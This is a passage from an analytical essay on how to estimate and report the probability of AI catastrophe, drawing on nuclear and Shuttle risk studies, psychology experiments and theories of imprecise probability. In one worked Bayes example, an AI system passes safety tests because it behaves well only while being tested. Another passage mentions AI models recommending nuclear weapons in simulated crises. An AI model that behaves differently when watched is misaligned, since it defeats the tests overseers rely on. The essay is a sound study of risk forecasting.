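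A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. The stated margin of error was a factor of five in either direction, but the group thought the study's error margins were generally much too narrow. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, called the peer review inadequate, and accepted the group's warning against relying on the absolute risk figures.

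Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years, so the study's estimate implied about a 2 percent chance of a melt by that date. This suggests the estimate was too low, but one accident isn't enough to be sure. American plants have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and none of the kind studied has had another melt. The study's estimate implies about a 20 percent chance of at least one melt over that whole period.

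The study did better at identifying which accidents to worry about. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, while the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and slowly drained the cooling water, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The accident restored the study's reputation, but it also showed that one of the study's predictions was too pessimistic. The prediction was that molten fuel would eat through the concrete floor, but the steel vessel at Three Mile Island held.

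### The Space Shuttle

NASA had also tried fault trees in the 1960s but, as Bartel recounts, backed away because the numbers were so uncertain. After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the Shuttle program's 25th flight, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

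The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost a second one, *Columbia*, in 2003, which makes one loss in about 68 flights. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of losing at least two was 39 percent. Under the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million. The record therefore fits the engineers' figure well and comes close to refuting the managers' figure.

A base rate would have been enough to cast doubt on the managers' estimate. Feynman reported that a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. The officer thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might lower the rate to about 1 in 100. Feynman found no reason to believe, as the managers did, that the Shuttle was a thousand times safer than that.

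NASA returned to detailed risk models after the *Challenger* accident. Near the end of the programme, its analysts used what they had learned about the Shuttle's weaknesses to estimate that each early flight had carried a risk of about 1 in 10. At that rate, the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* had only an 8 percent chance, so either NASA had been lucky or the new estimate was too high.

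## How much probability belongs to outcomes nobody has listed?

A fault tree contains only the failures somebody thought of, and the same is true of any list of ways a new technology could turn out. Forecasters often end such a list with a category for "all other problems". Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people give this category far too little probability, even when they know the subject well.

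### The car that wouldn't start

The best-known of these experiments dates from 1978 and is reprinted in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012). The three psychologists asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the branches of a fault tree. One group saw six named causes plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees missing three of those named causes. Everyone read that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

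If the students had noticed what was missing, they should have added to "other" the share that the first group gave to the missing causes. The same psychologists later repeated the task with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for both students and mechanics.

| Who answered | Causes missing from the tree | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
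|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing probability to "other", while students who saw the same tree moved 16 percent. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people). However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

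In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list of AI dangers could therefore make AI look safer overall, while making the listed dangers look more important than they are.

The obvious explanation is that people forget what they can't see. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers another explanation, that people start by giving every branch an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share rises from 14 percent with seven branches to 25 percent with four, so "other" would grow somewhat whichever causes were missing. This would also explain why a cause seemed more important when Fischhoff and colleagues split it into two branches. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work, supports the general effect but found that it depended on context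 more than expected. If the equal-share explanation is even partly right, the number of boxes for bad outcomes on a questionnaire will affect how much probability people give them.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula for the judged probability of A rather than B, when exactly one of them is true:

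P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Under the theory, a broad description also usually has less support than its parts combined. In one experiment, people put the probability that an American's death has a natural cause at 58 percent. Other people gave 18 percent to cancer, 22 percent to heart attacks and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent.

Doctors also give diagnoses less probability when they are not listed by name. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford University. Half of them divided 100 percent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50 percent. The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent,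 although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent on the short list to 16 percent on the long one.

Probability estimates can add up to more than 100 percent when people judge one outcome against several others lumped together. Redelmeier and colleagues divided a heart attack patient's future into four possible outcomes and asked each of 52 doctors about only one. The average estimates added up to 164 percent. There was no such excess when they asked some medical students for the chance that the patient would survive a hospital stay and others for the chance that he would die. Those averages were 78 and 21 percent, which suggests that people don't simply favour whatever outcome they are asked about.

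A forecast about AI can therefore depend on which outcome is described in more detail. Suppose "AI goes badly" has a support of 1 and "AI goes well" has 9, which gives a 10 percent chance of a bad outcome. Naming three particular disasters might raise the support for a bad outcome to 2, and its probability to 2/11, or 18 percent. If describing several ways for things to go well then doubles the support for a good outcome to 18, the probability of a bad one returns to 10 percent. An essay that describes ten disasters and dismisses every other future as "or we get lucky" will probably raise readers' estimates of a bad outcome, and a company prospectus with ten benefits and a line about "other risks" will probably lower them. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, which seems like good advice for AI forecasts too.

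More evidence can make the problem worse. Brenner and Koehler describe a study in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. When the researchers added information that implicated every suspect more strongly, the sum of these probabilities rose further. Similarly, someone who reads persuasive cases for five rival accounts of how AI will fail may assign too much probability to each.

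Longer lists don't always raise an estimate, though. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical examples of a category didn't change its judged probability, while naming unusual ones lowered it. In related work, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause". Redden and Frederick found in the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) that extra detail can make an event seem less likely by making the description harder to take in. A question that mentions two far-fetched AI disasters "or any other" may therefore get a lower answer than one that mentions none. The upward bias is more reliable when people judge each disaster separately and somebody adds up the answers.

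### "Something else"

The researchers could measure the error in these experiments because they knew what they had left out. A forecaster who has listed everything they can think of doesn't know what is missing, so they can't measure their error this way. They can complete the list with a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list", but then they need a way to decide how much probability to give it and how evidence should change that probability.

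Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, meaning the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. In a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and said it was "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". A catch-all hypothesis can cover the unlisted possibilities, but nobody can say how likely the evidence is under it, because it combines unknown hypotheses that would each make the evidence more or less likely.

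Suppose a new AI system passes all its safety tests. Beforehand, a forecaster had given 60 percent to the hypothesis that it is safe, 30 percent to the hypothesis that it behaves well only during tests, and 10 percent to something else. A safe system would have a 90 percent chance of passing, and one that behaves well only during tests would have a 60 percent chance. If "something else" would never lead to a pass, the updated probabilities are 75, 25 and 0 percent. If it would always lead to a pass, they are about 66, 22 and 12 percent. In both cases the first hypothesis is three times as probable as the second, so the forecaster can compare the two without knowing anything about the third, but can't calculate the exact probability of either without estimating how likely "something else" was to lead to a pass.

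That range is narrow because the named hypotheses explain the evidence well. Suppose the system does something that had only a 1 percent chance under either of them. If it also had a 1 percent chance under "something else", the catch-all stays at 10 percent, but if it had a 50 percent chance under "something else", the catch-all rises to 85 percent. Surprising evidence is a good reason to suspect that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't show how strong that suspicion should be.

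### Counting past surprises

One way to estimate the probability of unlisted outcomes is to count how often new kinds of outcome have turned up so far. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a method for this while codebreaking in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a database holds 40 AI incidents and 10 of them are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 10/40, or 25 percent.

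To see why this works, suppose we take one incident out of the database and check whether any of the other 39 is of the same kind. None will be if the incident is one of the 10 whose kind has occurred only once. So if each of the 40 incidents in turn had been the last to arrive, 10 of them would have been of a kind not seen before.

The method assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed mix of kinds. AI incidents fit these assumptions badly, because new systems can fail in ways that older ones could not, and a failure that spreads between companies produces several related incidents. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. Somebody who describes incidents in enough detail will find all 40 unique and get an estimate of 100 percent, while somebody who uses three broad categories may get zero. Even a sound estimate of 25 percent wouldn't show whether the next new kind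 of incident will embarrass a company or kill a million people.

A record of whole projects is more useful, because it includes failures from causes nobody had listed. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, and that engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction, but it collapsed in 1976. Engineers who have ruled out every cause they know should still hesitate to estimate a probability of failure far below 1 in 300, unless they can show that their checks would have caught most of the earlier failures. Forecasters of transformative AI have no comparable record to start from.

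Forecasters could at least look at how often people are surprised in general. Slovic and colleagues summarise experiments in which people gave a range that they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside the range 20 to 50 percent of the time, rather than the expected 2 percent. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. These studies measured surprises about quantities, and surprises about which outcomes are possible may be more or less common. Still, a forecaster who reserves 2 percent for the unexpected should probably ask why they expect to do so much better than these people did.

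### When a new outcome turns up

Eventually somebody thinks of an outcome that wasn't on the list. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't handle this, because it only moves probability among outcomes that already had some. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that the old outcomes should keep their probabilities relative to one another. This follows from the assumption that learning of a new possibility doesn't change how people rank the bets they already understood.

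Suppose a forecaster gives a new technology a 60 percent chance of success, 30 percent of disappointment and 10 percent of disaster. A colleague points out a fourth outcome, in which one company uses the technology to take over most of the economy. If the forecaster gives this outcome 20 percent and keeps the other three in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, they each shrink by a fifth, to 48, 24 and 8 percent. Keeping the ratio fixed doesn't determine the 20 percent, which the forecaster has to supply.

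If the original list had a catch-all, the new outcome can take its probability from there. The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) propose splitting the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, again keeping the ratios among the old hypotheses. They describe the catch-all with a set of probabilities instead of one number, which raises the question of whether ignorance should get a single number. With enough data, an ordinary Bayesian's forecasts come to match those of the true hypothesis, as long as that hypothesis was on the list from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method lacks this guarantee, and offers a revised version that keeps a form of it.

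Keeping the old ratios is a mistake when the discovery bears on the old outcomes. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth. Its discovery added no new ages to the list, but it made an old Earth far more probable relative to a young one, and reverse Bayesianism would have kept that ratio the same. A defender could reply that the rule should apply to more detailed possibilities, such as "a young Earth with no unknown source of heat". The rule then holds, but it is little help to someone who wants to know the age of the Earth. Likewise, a forecaster who learns of a new way for AI to cause a disaster already on the list should usually raise the probability of that disaster relative to success.

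A discovery can also show that something once thought possible is not, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theory to allow for this. Karni and Vierø (2014) showed how people's choices could reveal how likely they think they are to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. For instance, someone who pays extra for the right to cancel a project may be expecting a surprise they can't describe. This method measures what people believe about the unknown, but those beliefs may be wrong.

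### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the missing item has been an outcome. A forecaster can also list every relevant outcome and overlook a flaw in the reasoning about them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates the risk of a catastrophe really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the full probability is

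P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The possibility of a sound argument then contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the possibility of a flawed one contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

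A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, though lives depend on it. American scientists also made a serious error in 1954, when they predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

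The weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is mostly guesswork. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total comes to two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York State, physicists argued that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or the stars, so the collider's would be safe too. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They repaired the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

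Ord and colleagues recommend supporting an argument with others that don't depend on it. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider did something similar for black holes. It argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. It added that if they didn't evaporate, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

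Most forecasts about AI give probabilities far above one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A one in a thousand chance of error hardly changes a forecast of 10 percent. But arguments about how future AI will behave are surely much less reliable than calculations in physics, so allowing for error can still change a forecast a lot, in either direction. Soares put the risk in Carlsmith's scenario above 77 percent. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the reasoning behind a 77 percent estimate is flawed, and would say 10 percent if it were, their estimate should be about 44 percent.

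The correction is largest for very low figures that come from multiplying the probabilities of steps. Thorstad's steps gave 0.00002 percent, and he used that as his overall estimate, with no visible allowance for a mistake in the list of steps. A 1 percent chance of such a mistake, with a 1 percent chance of disaster if there is one, would raise the total to about 0.01 percent, 500 times his estimate. The formula doesn't suit every low number, because people who allowed for being wrong before stating their probability would count the same doubt twice.

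### Good surprises and bad ones

A common reply is that unlisted outcomes may be good as well as bad, so a larger catch-all need not mean a larger risk. Whether this is right depends on the risk among the listed outcomes. If the catch-all gets a probability c, and disasters make up a share d of the listed outcomes and a share b of the unlisted ones, the total risk is

(1 − c)d + cb.

The catch-all therefore raises the estimated risk only if b is greater than d. Suppose c is 20 percent and b is 2 percent, so that 98 percent of unlisted outcomes are harmless or better. Someone whose list gives a 0.1 percent risk should raise their estimate to 0.48 percent, almost five times as high. Someone whose list gives 10 percent should lower it to 8.4 percent. Ord and colleagues give the same answer to a similar objection. They argue that when an argument concludes a catastrophe is extremely unlikely,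 almost any other probability would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate.

The reply is stronger when it concerns unknown safeguards. A listed disaster may fail to happen for a reason nobody foresaw, as when the steel vessel at Three Mile Island held the molten fuel. Such surprises lower d itself. The reply is also stronger when weighing benefits against harms, since an unforeseen cure can make up for an unforeseen accident, though not for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the cure.

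Ord and colleagues also use the idea of balance, to explain why their argument doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel. The risks of building and not building AI are less evenly balanced, because people have described plausible ways for a system more capable than humans to do enormous harm. Refusing to build it could also do unforeseen harm, but it is harder to see how that would include the sudden death of most people.

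The figure that matters is therefore how often unlisted outcomes turn out to be disasters, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about it too. Many past technologies had harmful effects their makers didn't foresee. Slovic and colleagues mention the side effects of the pesticide DDT, acid rain from burning fossil fuels, and levees that encouraged people to build on flood plains. None of these killed close to a tenth of humanity, so someone who thinks AI is like earlier technologies has good reason to put the figure very low. Someone who compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species will put it much higher, because the animals that died out after humans spread could not have foreseen most of the causes.

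## Is a single probability the right kind of answer?

Every method described so far produces a single number, and each requires the forecaster to guess something important. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such numbers. Others would replace the number with a range, add a statement of how well supported it is, or score the evidence for and against separately.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

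The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that nobody can supply one for these estimates. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for evidence before changing any laws. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as research, or to giving unique events a probability in principle.

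They see three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is sound, and they think none works for AI, which leaves only "feelings dressed up as numbers". The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but they think no reference class is close enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution can't be used to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they do, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is to point to the forecaster's record, but nobody has a record on events like this one.

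They also argue that even a very long record wouldn't expose someone who exaggerates small risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster scores better under the logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier rule. But the two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up one in a hundred of that mix, so a test made up of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events, and 1 percent is right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of them happens. Such a test could catch a general habit of exaggeration, though it wouldn't show whose judgment carries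 over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules push forecasts up. The logarithmic rule penalizes a near-zero forecast severely if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range, weighted by how likely each value is. That average may be well above the typical value, but it is also the right probability to use when betting.

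### The unstated number

Verbal estimates are no better supported than numerical ones, and they are less clear, as Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). People are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Pluto would take extraordinary luck, while reaching Andromeda would take new laws of physics. Percentages let people express that difference. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about unique events in general, so his essay answers a broader objection than theirs.

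A stronger reply is that a decision can depend on a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If only expected costs matter, the measure is worth buying when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance is lower than that, or as if the measure wouldn't work. The government needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below 1 in 5,000, so it would make the same choice at 1 percent as at 20 percent.

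Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible, and nobody needs a forecast to choose those. But they also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter under their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable, and whether a good policy shouldn't also hold up if the risk is high. That objection seems right. Their best defence is the political principle that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. Readers may well accept that principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

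Another commenter pointed out a problem for both sides. An overall probability of AI catastrophe already includes whatever people will do to prevent one. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a space agency would deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but the agency would still need to deflect it. Someone deciding whether to adopt a policy therefore needs two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without it.

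### Ranges and Ellsberg's urn

Keynes thought that some evidence doesn't support any particular number. Modern theories of imprecise probability develop this idea by representing a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion about everything, and together they represent one person's beliefs. If the members' probabilities for an AI catastrophe run from 1 to 20 percent, that range describes the person's view.

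The best-known argument for ranges comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
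| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices if a person just wants the best chance of winning. The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue. The second implies that blue is more likely than red, because yellow wins in either bet. The choices make sense with ranges of probabilities, because in each pair these people picked the bet whose odds they knew. Ellsberg called this behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and denied that anyone could infer meaningful probabilities from it.

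A preference for known odds doesn't prove that ranges are rational, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people may instead suspect that anyone offering an unusual bet has an advantage. In that case, they may assign a precise probability to the urn being rigged against them. It also reports that some experiments have found this preference to be less common than people usually assume.

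A better argument starts from the difference between indifference and indecision. Someone who is indifferent between two bets will take whichever one has its prize raised by a dollar. Someone offered either $100 if a fair coin lands heads or $100 if a little-known technology succeeds by 2050 may be unable to choose, even after the second prize rises to $101. This would be strange if they gave the technology a probability of exactly 50 percent, but we would expect it if their probability covered a range.

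### Evidence that widens the range

Probability ranges behave oddly when forecasters learn new information. Suppose that half the AI systems in a large batch have a hidden flaw, so a system picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being flawed. An inspector examines it and reports either "flawed" or "sound". Nobody knows how reliable the inspector is, so the forecaster gives a range of 20 to 90 percent for the probability that any given report is correct.

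If the inspector is right with probability q, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after a report of "flawed" as

0.5q ÷ (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q.

After a report of "sound", it is 1 − q. The forecaster's probability goes from exactly 50 percent to a range of 20 to 90 percent after one report, or 10 to 80 percent after the other. Philosophers call this dilation. The forecaster knows in advance that either report will make their view vaguer. A forecaster who put the inspector's reliability at exactly 55 percent would move to 55 or 45 percent.

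Defenders of ranges can reply that this is the correct result. Once the report is in, whether the system is flawed depends entirely on whether the inspector was right, and the forecaster has only a vague view about that. But it still seems odd that someone with good statistics would end up worse informed after hearing a possibly worthless opinion. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines two possible remedies: changing the rule for learning from evidence, and excluding the sets of probabilities that lead to dilation.

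### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, goes further and argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He starts with a case that seems to favour his opponents. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular number seems right for the chance that the next object is toothpaste, and a range of 10 to 80 percent seems natural.

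Such a range causes trouble when a person has to act on it. Suppose someone puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 10 to 80 percent and knows that a bookmaker will offer two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. People with a precise probability always take at least one, because Bet A is worth taking below 60 percent and Bet B is worth taking above 40. But this person's range extends well above and below both thresholds, so each bet seems optional when it is offered. They may refuse both and give up a certain $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

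Elga then rejects the rules that might prevent this. One is to bet according to the middle of the range, which here is 45 percent. But if the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45 percent, it is also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45 for a $100 ticket. Under another rule, refusing Bet A should narrow the range to 60 to 80 percent, which would make Bet B attractive. By the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make a person more confident that it will rain. Other rules are to plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A, or to judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money could win or lose the same amounts on Bet B whether or not they refused Bet A, so rationality can't require different choices in the two cases.

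The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In July 2026, a commenter in an online discussion of Elga's paper argued similarly that someone who knows both bets are coming can choose A, B, both or neither. Taking both is better than taking neither whatever the weather, so they can rule out "neither" without using a probability. Elga would call this judging the sequence, and would ask what stops the person from refusing Bet B once Bet A has gone. Still, governments and companies routinely review related decisions together, and his standard seems stricter than they need.

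Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his earlier argument doesn't apply to people who choose the option with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected gain under the least favourable probability in their range. Such a person foresees that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, because it has an expected loss of $7.50 if the chance of rain is 10 percent. If they take Bet A, they will take Bet B too and be sure of gaining $5, so they take both.

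However, this rule can lead people to pay to avoid relevant information. In the inspector example, a ticket that costs $40 and pays $100 if the system is flawed has an expected gain of $10 before any report. After either report, the worst case is a 20 or 10 percent chance of a flaw, depending on the report, so the forecaster will turn the ticket down. A forecaster who follows the rule and expects this would pay up to $10 to delay the report until they had bought the ticket.

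Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't help anyone choose a number, because he allows that the same evidence may permit several precise probabilities.

### One number, and how easily it would move

A middle view keeps the single number but also reports its resilience, meaning how stable it is likely to be as new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which could be biased to any degree in either direction. The probability of heads is 50 percent for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, Laplace's rule gives 50.5 percent for the first coin and 92 percent for the second.

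Alexander uses a similar example to argue that probabilities needn't show how much the speaker knows. In his view, 50 percent describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know what it is based on can ask. He is right about what the number means, but someone who reads a forecast in a report usually can't ask, so it is better for the forecaster to include the basis for it.

A forecaster can supplement a single probability by describing how it might change. One might say, "10 percent, but a year of research has a one in three chance of raising that to 24 percent, and otherwise would lower it to 3." Weighted by their chances, the possible later figures average 10 percent, as coherence requires. Another forecaster could say 10 percent and expect to stay between 9 and 11. If they had to bet today, both should accept the same odds. But the first has much more reason to pay for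 the research, or to delay a decision that can't be reversed.

Stating an estimate's resilience also lets people admit uncertainty without rounding their numbers. A forecaster who believes 0.4 percent may say "about zero" to avoid seeming too exact, but readers can't tell whether that means 0.4 percent or one in a million. Alexander's essay cites research in which the last digit of superforecasters' estimates, such as the 3 in 23 percent, carried information. That is good evidence for the kinds of questions superforecasters usually answer, but it doesn't show that the second digit of anyone's p(doom) carries much information.

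However, a forecast can be resilient without being well informed. A stubborn person's forecast is resilient because they ignore evidence, and a forecast for 2100 may be resilient because little relevant evidence will arrive soon. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration expected that almost nothing that happened by 2030 would move them far from 0.1 percent, which could reflect either good reasons or a closed mind. It therefore helps if forecasters also name the evidence that would change their number.

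### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a larger change. He thinks that probability suits randomness, and that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance instead. For example, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to such advice.

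Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll? Lohn gives three answers to three slightly different questions.

- The evidence guarantees one star among six sides, so the *Belief* in a star is 1/6.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable *probability* is 1/3.
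- Only two sides are known to be blank, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6.

Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance. Both measures come from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. For the die, they are the lowest and highest chances of a star that fit what the person has seen, so they work like an imprecise probability. Lohn warns that this no longer holds in general once people combine conflicting evidence.

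The theory makes most sense when the evidence comes from a source that may be unreliable. In Lohn's courtroom example, an 80 percent reliable witness accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives 80 percent Belief that he is guilty. The other 20 percent doesn't count as Belief that he is innocent, because if the witness is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing either way.

For AI, Lohn would describe an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1. They are certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He writes them as [C, N, I], so the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To recover a probability, he ignores I and calculates

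p = C/(C + N).

An expert who says "25 percent" could then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], claiming complete knowledge and a Plausibility of only 0.25, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], claiming almost no knowledge and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn adds that some people who say "25 percent" may be giving their Belief, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75].

### Do the two camps share a Belief?

Lohn applies this formula to the collaboration's two camps, whose starting probabilities of 0.1 percent and 25 percent differ by a factor of 250. He shows that they could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The skeptics' numbers might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much they don't know.

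But this depends on the formula's assumption that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence people already have. The concerned group's 25 percent would then be based on 0.2 percent of the relevant information. If we instead divide each camp's missing evidence evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same numbers give about 25 percent for the skeptics and 50 percent for the concerned group. The 250-fold disagreement becomes twofold, although neither camp has changed its view of the existing evidence.

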